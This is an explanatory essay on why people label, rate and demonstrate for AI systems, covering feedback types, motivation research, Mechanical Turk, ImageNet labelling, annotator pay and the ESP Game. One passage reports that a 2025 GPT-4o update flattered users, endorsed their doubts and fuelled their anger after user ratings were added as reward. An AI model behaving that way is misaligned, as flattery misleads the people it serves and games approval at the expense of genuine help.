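# Why people help and teach AI systems

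## What help learning systems need, and how motives are studied

Most AI systems now in use learned at least part of what they do from people. Someone labeled a photograph "cat", wrote a good answer for a chatbot to copy, or picked the better of two answers. Companies pay many of these people by the item or by the hour. Others are unpaid and play games that produce labels as a by-product, or sort images for a science project in their spare time. In some classrooms, pupils teach a software character because teaching helps them learn. They may work harder for the character than for themselves, which researchers call the protégé effect. An *annotator* is anyone, paid or not, who produces labels, ratings or written examples for an AI system. Engineers say a system has a *human-in-the-loop* when people keep supplying such judgments while it trains or runs.

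Why these people help matters to anyone who relies on them, because a reward that keeps one group working may discourage another. Their reasons also depend on the kind of help the system needs, since writing a page of expert advice takes far more knowledge and effort than pressing a button.

### Five forms of help

Suppose a shop wants software to deal with complaints. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked, the second in a month, and that she wants a refund. An employee could help the software in five ways.

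The simplest kind of help is a **label**. For example, a shop employee reads a message and marks it "refund request". The shop collects thousands of these labeled messages. A program predicts the label of each one, compares its prediction with the employee's label, and adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) to make the same mistake less likely. After many rounds, it can sort messages that no employee has read. This method is called supervised learning. Its weakness is that the program learns careless labels as readily as careful ones.

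To teach the model to answer complaints as well as sort them, the employee can supply a **demonstration**, which here means a reply she writes herself. A language model produces text piece by piece, and training on demonstrations makes each next piece of her reply more probable whenever the model receives a similar complaint. This is supervised learning again, with a whole reply in place of the one-word label. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows why a model needs this stage. Lambert gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a large model that had only learned to continue text from the web. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and unrelated scraps of web text. A model with the further training gave a two-sentence answer and stopped.

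With **evaluative feedback**, the software drafts the reply and the employee rates it with a thumbs up or down or a score out of ten. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines this form as any judgment that assigns a number to an output, such as 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, and a program that chooses actions and adjusts its choices this way is called a learning agent. The employee does not need to know how to write a good reply, or to explain what was wrong with a bad one.

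OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows a drawback of that convenience. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and among other changes it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new source of reward. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably amplified the shift. The owner of the cracked kettle, for example, may well press thumbs-up on a reply that agrees with her but doesn't help her get a refund.

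In a **preference comparison**, the software drafts two replies and the employee picks the better one. Lambert points out that people generally find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and researchers also assume that comparing replies is easier than giving them absolute scores. Some interfaces let the annotator record how strongly she prefers a reply on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers have often reduced the answer to A or B before training. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how people would score a reply. The language model is then trained on new complaints using the reward model's scores, so no person has to read every reply. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The employee's preferred reply may still be bad, for example if both drafts promise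 a voucher that the shop does not offer.

Finally, the employee can set out beforehand what a good reply must contain. Such a **rubric**, a checklist of weighted criteria, might look like this for the kettle:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Offers the refund the customer asked for | 5 |
| Acknowledges that this is the second cracked kettle | 3 |
| Says when the money will arrive | 2 |
| Blames the customer | −2 |

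A grader, typically another language model, checks the reply against each line and adds up the weights. A reply that offers the refund and gives a date but overlooks the first kettle scores 7 out of 10, and training pushes the model towards replies that score higher. Real rubrics are longer. One that Lambert reprints, for a request to plan a museum exhibit, has ten criteria, some of them hard rules (exactly five artefacts) and others looser principles (clear, well-organised writing).

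Not every task needs a human judge. A program can check a sum against the known result, but it can't check a reply to an angry customer that way. For tasks without a known result, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. Language models now also compare answers and write many of the rubrics. Much of the research assumes that a rubric a model derives from a reference answer is about as informative as one an expert writes. The demand for experts who write rubrics depends a good deal on whether that assumption is correct.

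Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, whereas a model's judgments are consistent but biased. If a hundred people judge the same answer, their errors will partly cancel out, but a model biased toward long apologies will repeat that error every time. He reports that human data is still used in training and that companies regard it as a serious competitive advantage, though no study has settled the best mix of human and model data across a broad range of tasks.

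The five forms of help take different amounts of effort, which narrows the range of likely motives. A user might click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in passing for almost no reason, but few people would write fifty example replies to strangers' complaints on a whim.

### Helping with and without knowing it

The shop's employee knows that she is teaching a machine, but many helpers do not. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, repeats a common distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or a remark not addressed to the machine. A customer who closes the chat window, or types the same question again, has in effect rated the reply without meaning to. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) counts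 billions of ordinary web users among the people who produce and refine machine-learning data through their clicks and journeys, often without consent, acknowledgement or pay.

Knowing is also a matter of degree. In *The Dimensions of Data Labor*, Li, Vincent and colleagues (2023) distinguish between people knowing that somebody is capturing their activity and knowing what it is used for. Wikipedia's editors know that the site stores every edit, but they may not know that the text is used to train language models. People who identify the pictures in reCAPTCHA, a security check on websites, produce image labels, but only some of them realise it.

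NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in the southern Indian city of Karur for $90 a month. The factory had her wear a camera three times while she worked. She learned from the reporter that the footage records her hand movements as demonstrations for robots that may one day do the packing. Other workers sign up for such filming because it pays by the hour. A robot can learn as much from her footage as from theirs, but only they have a reason for supplying it. Kirubakaran's reason is for keeping her job, so it would be a mistake to count her among people who chose to teach a machine.

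Telling people more about what their work is for could make them more or less willing to help. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) proposes that instructions to data workers should explain a task's purpose and why it matters to users, because this could improve motivation and satisfaction. That seems plausible when workers would approve of the purpose. But Li and colleagues mention that contributors to Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers, reported that they would lose motivation if others used their work primarily for profit.

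### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

Psychology offers two basic terms for describing the motives of people who know they are helping an AI system. *Intrinsic motivation* means doing something because the activity itself is interesting or meaningful. *Extrinsic motivation* means doing it for a separate reward, such as pay, a prize or access to a service. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on the early work of the psychologist Edward Deci, explains where the distinction came from. Behaviourists explained actions by the rewards that followed them, which left play and exploration unexplained because both seemed to occur without any outside reward.

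A person can have both kinds of motive at once. An employee may enjoy improving the shop's software and also want the overtime pay. Some motives fit neither kind well. For example, a person who corrects a machine so that it will treat later customers fairly has an aim outside the activity but gets no reward for it.

Ryan and Deci (2000) argue in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* that extrinsic motives themselves vary considerably in how far a person acts from her own will. Two annotators might earn the same hourly rate, but one chose the job over several others because she thinks the product is useful, while the other works under a supervisor who counts her clicks. Both work for money, but they probably work differently.

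Ryan and Deci's wider account, *self-determination theory*, holds that intrinsic motivation depends on three psychological needs: *autonomy* (acting by one's own choice), *competence* (feeling capable and effective), and *relatedness* (feeling connected to other people). In the complaints office, the employee might have autonomy if she could choose which replies to correct, feel competent if she could see the software improve after her corrections, and feel some relatedness if her team discussed the hard cases. An annotator who works alone on items that someone else has picked, and never hears what became of them, gets very little of any of the three. The theory suggests that such an annotator works for the pay and will stop when the pay stops.

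### The drawing experiment and crowding out

In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that adding a reward to an activity people already enjoy does not always make them more motivated to do it. They divided preschool children who liked to draw into three groups. They promised one group a reward for drawing and then gave it, gave the second group a surprise reward, and gave the third group no reward. Afterwards, when no more rewards were on offer, they recorded how long the children chose to draw.

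*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that children who had expected a reward later spent significantly less time drawing than children in the other two groups. Their drawings had also received slightly lower marks for quality.

The children in the surprise group also received a reward, so a reward in itself cannot explain the drop. Only the promised group had been told beforehand that they would get a reward for drawing. Psychologists call the result the overjustification effect. The broader term for an external reward weakening intrinsic motivation is *crowding out*.

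The loss of interest has two standard explanations. According to self-perception theory, people work out why they do things partly by watching themselves, so a child who has drawn for a prize may conclude that the prize was her reason for drawing. Self-determination theory attributes the loss to reduced autonomy, because the bargain turned a free choice into something closer to a duty. The drawing experiment fits both theories, and they make the same prediction about the complaints office. If an employee corrects the software's replies because she likes doing it, and the shop pays her for each correction for a month and then stops, she should then make fewer corrections than if the shop had never offered her anything.

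Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. Lepper, who led the 1973 experiment, and his colleagues Corpus and Iyengar (2005) describe the early findings as showing that rewards *can* undermine an *existing* interest when they are superfluous, conspicuous and conditional on the activity. The children would have drawn anyway, so their reward was superfluous. Someone who labels photographs all day to pay the rent mostly would not do it otherwise, so her wage is not superfluous, and she may have little interest for it to undermine. Santy and colleagues allow that small, well-judged incentives can get people started, but they also argue that relying on pay alone risks lowering the quality of AI data. The experiment with preschool children cannot support that claim without evidence from annotators.

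### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot observe motives directly, so they infer them from what people say, what people do when an incentive changes, and what people are willing to give up.

Asking people about their motives is the cheapest method, and the only one that can turn up a reason the researcher had not thought of. It also encourages respectable answers, such as "I wanted to help science" instead of "I was bored". Surveys of volunteers tend to reach the keen ones who stayed and miss those who tried the task once and left. If people infer their motives from their own behaviour, as in self-perception theory, even an honest answer is partly a guess. Answers about imagined situations are even less reliable. The Wikidata contributors said that commercial use would put them off, but this does not show that they would leave. Kirubakaran could not have made sense of a survey about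 reasons for training robots before the reporter arrived.

An experiment doesn't rely on people's own accounts of their motives. The shop could pick half of its staff by lot and pay them a bonus for every reply they rate. Since chance alone decides who gets the bonus, a clear difference in the number of ratings must come from the bonus. The experiment measures what the bonus added for these people over these weeks, but not why they were rating replies in the first place. If the bonus changes nothing, the staff may care about the work, or the bonus may have been too small to notice. Staff who took the job for its wages may also respond differently from volunteers.

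The timing of measurement can also mislead. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett measured free drawing after the reward had ended, whereas a company that pays its annotators every week mostly sees what they do while they are being paid. One study could correctly find that pay increases output, and another that it reduces later interest.

Sacrifice is another kind of evidence about motives. An employee who stays an hour late, unpaid, to correct the software gives stronger evidence that she cares about quality than one who only ticks a box saying so on a form. But the lost hour shows only that she valued something more than the time. She may like the task, want to impress her manager, or fear for her job. The same sacrifice is also harder for some people than for others, since giving up ten dollars usually matters more to a student than to a surgeon.

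Choices also depend on the options people have and how a screen displays them. Lambert, drawing on development economics, warns against treating what people choose as proof of what they think is better. Li and colleagues give an example from paid online work, where people sometimes complete suspicious requests that violate their privacy because they need the extra income. They probably do so because they can't afford to refuse, rather than because they care little about privacy.

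## Workers paid by the item: ImageNet, Mechanical Turk and outsourced labelling

For most of the past two decades, researchers could buy labels by the million on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace Amazon opened in 2005. Companies and researchers, known as requesters, posted small tasks such as labeling pictures, transcribing recordings and answering surveys, and workers did them for a few cents each. The site was named after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. The company had not said how many were still active when it announced the site's closure on 30 September 2026.

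Requesters on Mechanical Turk could change the pay or the wording of a task and see how workers responded. This made the site convenient for studying why annotators work, as well as for buying labels.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of the 80,000 or so noun concepts in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Search engines could supply thousands of candidates for each concept, but most of them were wrong, so somebody had to look at every picture. Li (2010) reported in her lecture slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, that on average only 26% of the candidates for a mammal showed the right animal, and only 4% did for the walrus.

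Li estimated how long that would take, assuming 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates for each, and three people to check every candidate. At two pictures a second, the work would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without a break. She concluded that "no graduate students would want to do this project". A thousand people working at once could do it in about a week. In the summer of 2008, the group discovered Mechanical Turk.

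Each task gave workers a definition of the category, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and told them to click on the good ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt the procedure to make new test sets and used the original grid size of 48. Some workers skipped the definition, which caused trouble with words like "keyboard", since one of its WordNet senses is a rack of hooks for keys. The ImageNet group therefore added a short quiz on the definition.

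Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the category. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, explain how the group set it. For every category, at least ten people first voted on a small random sample of pictures. From these votes the group calculated how likely a picture was to be correct after any given combination of yes and no answers:

| Votes so far | Probability for "cat" | Probability for "Burmese cat" |
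|---|---|---|
| One yes | 85% | 69% |
| Two yes | 97% | 83% |
| Three yes | 99% | 90% |
| Two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |

Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the probability passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 95%, for example, a picture would need two yes votes to be accepted as a cat but more than three to be accepted as a Burmese cat.

ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. The project's later slides, ImageNet (2017), credit 49,000 workers from 167 countries. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the total in August 2014 as 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. It also describes the yearly contest in which research groups trained programs on about 1.2 million of the pictures and compared the results. Santy and colleagues date the start of AI's deep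 learning era to AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that ImageNet made possible.

Simple judgments like these paid very little. A 2008 presentation by Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth, reproduced in Georgia Tech course slides, shows a worker receiving one cent for answering "Is this a dog?" *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) still paid one cent a picture, or $7.20 an hour assuming each picture took five seconds.

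Hourly rates of this kind apply only if the worker never stops. *Visual Genome* (2016), a project in which 33,000 workers described pictures in detail, designed its tasks to pay $6 to $8 an hour "if they work continuously". Few workers can, because they have to spend time looking for tasks. They also get nothing for tasks they abandon or that a requester rejects. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and put the median wage at about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

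### Gold questions and majority votes

Requesters rarely know who is doing their tasks or how carefully. One common check is to mix in *gold questions*, tasks whose answers the requester already knows. Suppose a requester includes ten yes-or-no gold questions and accepts work from anyone who gets at least seven right. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time will pass about 88% of the time, while someone who guesses will pass about 17% of the time. If the requester demands ten out of ten, the guesser will pass about 0.1% of the time, but the honest worker will pass only about 11% of the time. On Mechanical Turk, requesters paid nothing until they accepted the work, so a strict check could leave many honest workers unpaid.

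Quality checks can be quite lenient in practice. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reran the ImageNet task with 480 candidate pictures per worker, about 360 of them known ImageNet pictures. A submission failed if the worker picked fewer than a third of the known pictures, or fewer than 30 pictures in total. These limits catch workers who click a few pictures and leave, but they don't separate careful workers from mediocre ones.

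Requesters can also put the same question to several people and keep the majority's answer. Suppose three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one worker's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, because any of the three could be the wrong one. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time (0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896). With five such workers, it is right 94.2% of the time.

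This result does not hold when workers make the same mistakes. If all three are wrong on the same fifth of the pictures, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the requester has paid three workers for the accuracy of one. Voting lowers accuracy on pictures that mislead most people. If each worker has a 40% chance of getting such a picture right, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time, and adding more workers lowers that further. In practice, the gain from voting is usually somewhere in between. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) used labels bought on Mechanical Turk for news stories and photographs and found that majority voting could beat the median worker, but on one of the two sets the majority was right only 76.9% of the time.

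*Pervasive Label Errors* gives an example of workers collectively giving a wrong answer. An ImageNet picture of a camel spider was labelled "tick", and an algorithm had suggested "scorpion" instead. The workers could choose either label, both or neither. They should have chosen neither, because a camel spider is not a tick or a scorpion.

The same problem may explain why estimates of ImageNet's accuracy differ so much. Deng and colleagues had an independent group check pictures from 80 categories of mammals and vehicles, and 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 pictures from the contest themselves and found five errors, which gives the same figure. But for *Bugs in the Data* (2022), ecologists paid at a rate meant to come to about $50 an hour examined the contest's 13,450 validation pictures of wild animals and judged 12% of the labels wrong. Part of the difference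 comes from overlapping or poorly defined categories. A lay checker may also accept a picture of the wrong snake for the same reason the original workers did. Gold questions would catch such errors only if the requester had an expert answer them first.

The ImageNet group did not use voting for some tasks, such as drawing a tight box around an object. Drawing a box takes much longer than answering yes or no, so paying several people to draw the same one would waste money. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which one worker drew a box, a second checked it, and a third checked whether any object still lacked one. The group tested the two checkers with pictures whose correct answers it already knew. In an evaluation on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate.

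A majority vote also hides how divided the workers were. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* showed each picture to at least ten workers and recorded how many selected it as matching its label. For the original validation pictures the average was below 73%, so more than a quarter of the votes went against labels that the dataset presents as settled. This may not matter much for dogs and vehicles, but Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 346 papers on annotation in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that it matters a great deal for questions such as whether a remark is hateful. They cite evidence that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech that targets their own racial group, so a majority vote can discard the judgments of the people best placed to recognise it. They also find that workers in insecure positions give the answer they think the requester wants because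 they fear a penalty for an honest but unusual one, which means that their agreement is partly a result of the checks on their work.

### What workers say about their reasons

Mechanical Turk workers earned about $2 an hour, so they may have had reasons besides money for doing the work. Kaufmann, Schulze and Veit surveyed 431 of them for *More than Fun and Money* (2011). Pay and other external rewards strongly affected how much time people spent on the site, but for many workers intrinsic reasons were more important, especially the freedom to choose their tasks and the chance to use a variety of skills. We can't determine from the survey whether workers who enjoy choosing their tasks would do any of them unpaid.

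Krystal Kauffman began working on Mechanical Turk in 2015, after an illness forced her to work from home, and relied on it as a full-time job. Amazon and its supporters have said that they never intended it as one, and others have said that workers simply chose to accept low pay. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) answers that she "had no meaningful choice" and that single parents, caregivers and disabled people were in the same position.

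Krista Pawloski's reasons changed over the years. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article in the magazine In These Times, she recalls that she started in 2008, while on maternity leave, to earn some extra income. The Next Web reports that in 2012 she lost her job and went full time on the site, because it let her care for a son with special needs. A survey might have recorded her as a casual earner at first and as a dependent one a few years later. Both women became organisers for Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group, so they may be more critical of Amazon than most workers. But their accounts show that some workers valued flexible hours because they had no other way to earn, although in a questionnaire this could easily look like a preference for autonomy.

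Workers' behaviour is just as ambiguous. Of those who completed one *Visual Genome* task, 94.1% did more. They may have liked the work, found the pay better than elsewhere on the site, or needed whatever was available that day.

### Experiments on pay and purpose

Mason and Watts tested the effect of pay in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009). They asked Mechanical Turk workers to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order. They randomly assigned each worker to receive nothing extra, one cent, five cents or ten cents per set, and workers could stop at any time. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but no more accurately.

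The workers' own view of the pay may help explain this. When workers were asked afterwards what the task was worth, those on higher rates named higher figures, and those in every paid group thought they deserved somewhat more than they had received. If workers judge fairness by the rate they get, a higher rate won't make them feel well paid, so it gives them no special reason to take more care.

In a second experiment, Mason and Watts had workers look for hidden words in puzzles. Some earned money for each word and others only for each completed puzzle. Those paid by the puzzle did better work for less money. The way a requester pays can therefore affect quality even when the amount does not.

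In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner varied what they told workers about the purpose of a task. They hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to mark points in medical images and paid less for each further image, so every worker eventually had to decide whether to continue. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Chandler and Kapelner told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. They did not tell the other two groups the purpose, but they told one of these groups that its labels would be thrown away.

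People who knew about the cancer research were more likely to take part than people given no explanation, and they labeled more images, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Those who expected their work to be discarded labeled about as many images as the group given no explanation, but less accurately.

The task and the pay were identical for all three groups, so the groups should have behaved alike if the workers cared only about money. Workers might have taken the explanation as a clue about money, for example that a medical researcher would check the labels or post more tasks. But the group that expected its labels to be discarded was still paid and labelled just as many images, which suggests that these people kept working for the pay but stopped caring about the result.

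### Does pay spoil the data?

Santy and colleagues argue that relying on pay alone risks worse data. On sites like Mechanical Turk, the argument goes, requesters cut the work into pieces that take seconds, so that thousands of people can work at once. The pieces are dull and workers lose sight of their purpose, so pay becomes the only reason to continue and workers look for the fastest way to finish. Requesters respond with more money and tighter control, which weakens any remaining interest. Santy and colleagues contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where unpaid people produce some of the best data available.

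The experiments support part of this argument. Mason and Watts found that higher pay brought more effort but not more accurate answers, although Santy and colleagues cite their study in support of the common intuition that it brings both more effort and better work. Chandler and Kapelner's third group became careless once the work no longer had a purpose, as the argument predicts.

The evidence that pay itself does the damage is much weaker. If money had crowded out the workers' interest during the task, the people paid ten cents should have sorted pictures less accurately than the people who got nothing extra, and they didn't. Neither study looked at what workers did after the pay stopped, which is when the children in the drawing experiment lost interest. Pay could still erode interest over months or years, but a short task could not detect that. Chandler and Kapelner's first group also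 responded to a good cause while being paid, on a site where pay should already have crowded out such motives if it does so at all.

Paying for quality can also work. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), ran experiments on Mechanical Turk with bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks but not on others, seemingly depending on whether extra effort could produce a better answer. Someone who proofreads a text more slowly will find more mistakes, but someone who doesn't know what a camel spider is won't learn to identify one by looking at the picture longer. If labels are poor on the second kind of task, the requester needs workers who know more, because neither higher pay nor a more enjoyable task will supply the knowledge.

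Santy and colleagues suggest paying contributors afterwards, as a form of recognition, so that money does not become their reason for working. This follows from the drawing experiment, where the surprise reward did no harm. But a surprise payment would be useless to Kauffman, who had to know in advance whether a day's work would pay. The comparison with Wikipedia has a similar weakness, because Wikipedia's editors choose subjects they care about and can usually afford to work for nothing. Few people would draw boxes around the contents of vending machines as a hobby, so the practical choice for that sort of work is between better and worse ways of paying.

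### When the annotators use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) tested how many paid workers were using language models to do their tasks. The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text in, and trained a program to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers in the study had used a language model. The Next Web applied the upper figure to the whole site, reporting that "nearly half the workers" used AI. The study covered only a few dozen people doing one writing task, which chatbots do especially well, and models have improved greatly since then.

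A follow-up by the same group, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated language model use at about 30% when workers were given no instructions about it. Asking them not to use a model, and making it harder by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. But workers asked not to use one left more essential information out of their summaries. A requester who only wants good summaries might therefore be better off allowing models, but the text they produce is no use for studying how people write, and it is more uniform than human writing.

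Santy and colleagues see such shortcuts as a sign of lost interest, but piece rates could explain them equally well. A worker who earns $2 an hour and can finish a task in one minute instead of five has a good reason to use a chatbot, even if she finds medical research fascinating.

Many requesters now supply the AI themselves. A model proposes a label, and the worker only has to confirm or correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows mathematically why paying for accuracy fails under this arrangement. Suppose a requester pays ten cents for each correct label, and a careful worker catches half of the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong one time in five, checking raises the accuracy of her labels from 80% to 90% and earns her an extra cent per label on average. If the model is wrong one time in a hundred, checking raises accuracy from 99% to 99.5%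 and earns her an extra twentieth of a cent. The requester would have to pay $2 per correct label to make checking as worthwhile as before.

When workers earn a fixed amount for each correct answer, the necessary pay per label grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the model is wrong. Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay also grows under every other rule based only on accuracy, though it may grow more slowly under some. The result covers ordinary gold questions and payment for agreeing with other workers. A gold question is no longer much of a check on workers, since the model's answer is usually right and a worker can pass by accepting it.

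Their remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a small random share of the tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. With planted mistakes in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 40 cents, a worker who catches half of them earns an average of one extra cent per task. This average doesn't depend on how good the model is, because the requester decides how many mistakes to plant. The scheme fails if workers can tell the planted mistakes from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the model's past errors.

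The theory assumes that workers know how often the model errs and care only about money and effort. Chandler and Kapelner's results suggest that some people would check for other reasons, at least if they believed the labels mattered. Workers may also miss errors even when they aren't trying to save effort. Munir and colleagues report that people tend to accept a plausible suggestion from a machine, a bias known as anchoring. A bonus gives workers a reason to look harder, but it may not help them notice errors in a plausible suggestion.

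### Outsourced labeling in 2026

Paid labeling continued after Mechanical Turk closed. Pawloski says that the site had been declining for years and that many of its workers had already moved to competitors. Companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models, and some sell expert work at far higher rates.

For ordinary labeling, pay can be lower than it was on Mechanical Turk. Yang (2026) has so far interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia for *An AI job boom?*. Most do general tasks, such as drawing boxes on pictures for drones, self-driving cars and vending machines, and normally earn as little as A$6 (about US$4) a day, or less. They describe eye strain and back pain from the long hours. Chinese platforms often pay only after the work is approved, so people can spend hours on tasks and earn nothing. The workers have no employment contracts, and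 often don't know which company the data is for, or whether a person or an AI system is judging their work. All ten said they were getting less work as AI improved, and that the remaining tasks were harder and slower.

Yang's sample of ten people cannot represent a worldwide industry, but one finding bears directly on workers' motives. Companies want to keep experienced workers, who are faster, but many leave because the pay is so poor. Some companies therefore recruit disabled people through local government schemes, because the job is often their last resort and they are less likely to quit. These companies retain workers without making the job more interesting or better paid, so their low turnover is not a sign of satisfaction.

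Companies dispute some of the reports about wages, or say a contractor was responsible. In the best-known case, in 2021 and 2022, the outsourcing company Sama had workers in Kenya label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for harmful text. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that they could earn up to $3.74 after tax. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Kenyan annotators have since founded the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better conditions.

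Turkopticon's organisers had met with Amazon's staff to propose solutions to Mechanical Turk workers' complaints. Kauffman lists mass rejections of finished work, suspensions by faulty algorithms, and bans on people who shared an internet address with a family member. Amazon announced the closure of Mechanical Turk in a banner that only some workers saw, and most of those Kauffman met heard the news from one another. Amazon sent an email two days later, about a month before the closing date. Asked about the decision, an Amazon spokesperson said the company remained focused on giving all its customers the best possible experience.

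The EU's Platform Work Directive may help some workers. It gave member states until December 2026 to regulate employment status and management by algorithm, and The Next Web notes that it covers sites like Mechanical Turk. But it applies only to work done inside the EU, so it will not protect annotators in Nairobi.

Some outsourcing companies now also pay people to film themselves for robot training. Nilesh Christopher described one of them, Objectways, in the *Los Angeles Times* in November 2025. At its office in southern India, an employee wears a camera on his forehead and folds hand towels hundreds of times a day. He has to take each towel from a basket with his right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. If he misses a step or takes longer than a minute, he has to start again.

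## Labels from games, security checks and practice: the ESP Game, reCAPTCHA and DiagnosUs

Requesters on Mechanical Turk had to pay people to label pictures because few would have done it for free. Other projects have built labeling into something people already wanted or needed to do, such as playing a game, opening an email account or studying for a medical exam. The people who produce these labels may not care about them or even know that they exist.

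### The ESP Game: matching words with a stranger

In August 2003 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, put a free game online. Their aim, they explain in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), was to label most of the pictures on the web. They thought people would do this if the game was fun, but did not expect them to do it as volunteers.

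The ESP Game pairs two players at random and shows both the same picture. Neither knows who the other is, and they can't exchange messages or see each other's guesses. Each types words until both have typed the same one, though not necessarily at the same moment. They then score points and move on to the next picture. A round lasts two and a half minutes, and players who match on 15 pictures get a large bonus. They can skip a picture that is too hard only if both choose to.

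The only instruction to players is to "think like each other", which is why the game is named after extrasensory perception. Nobody asks them to describe the picture. Suppose the picture shows a brown handbag. A player wants to type whatever her partner will type, and the picture is the only thing she knows they have in common. The game's spelling checker used a dictionary of 73,000 English words, so two players who each picked one at random would match about once in 73,000 tries. If both players look at the handbag and think of the same ten words, such as "bag", "purse" and "brown", and each picks one at random, they will match once in ten tries. A player who cares only about her score therefore does best by typing true and fairly obvious words.

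Two players in the ESP Game could match on a word unrelated to the picture if they agreed on it beforehand. For example, a large group could use a popular website to agree to type "a" for every picture. Von Ahn and Dabbish made such plans difficult. The server started games only every 30 seconds, so friends who logged in together would probably get different partners, and it never paired two players with the same internet address. If players suddenly began matching much faster, that would suggest such a plan, and the server could pair them with recordings of earlier players who hadn't known about it. The recordings also gave people a partner when nobody else was online.

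Once a pair has agreed on "bag", the server makes it a *taboo word* for that picture so that later pairs don't keep giving the same label. The next pair cannot type "bag" or its plural and has to match on something else, perhaps "purse", which then becomes taboo too. The screen shows up to six taboo words. Each picture gets several labels this way, and the later ones tend to be more specific. When pairs keep skipping a picture because they can't agree on another word, the server retires it for several months.

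In the ESP Game's first four months, 13,630 people played and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. A pair of players agreed on 3.89 labels a minute on average. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock for 31 days could give one label to each of the 425 million pictures then in Google's index.

To check the quality of the labels, researchers showed 20 pictures, each with six labels from the ESP Game, to 15 people who had not played it. On average, these people said they would use 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with the picture. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but another 15 people, who described the pictures without seeing the labels, mostly chose the same words as the players.

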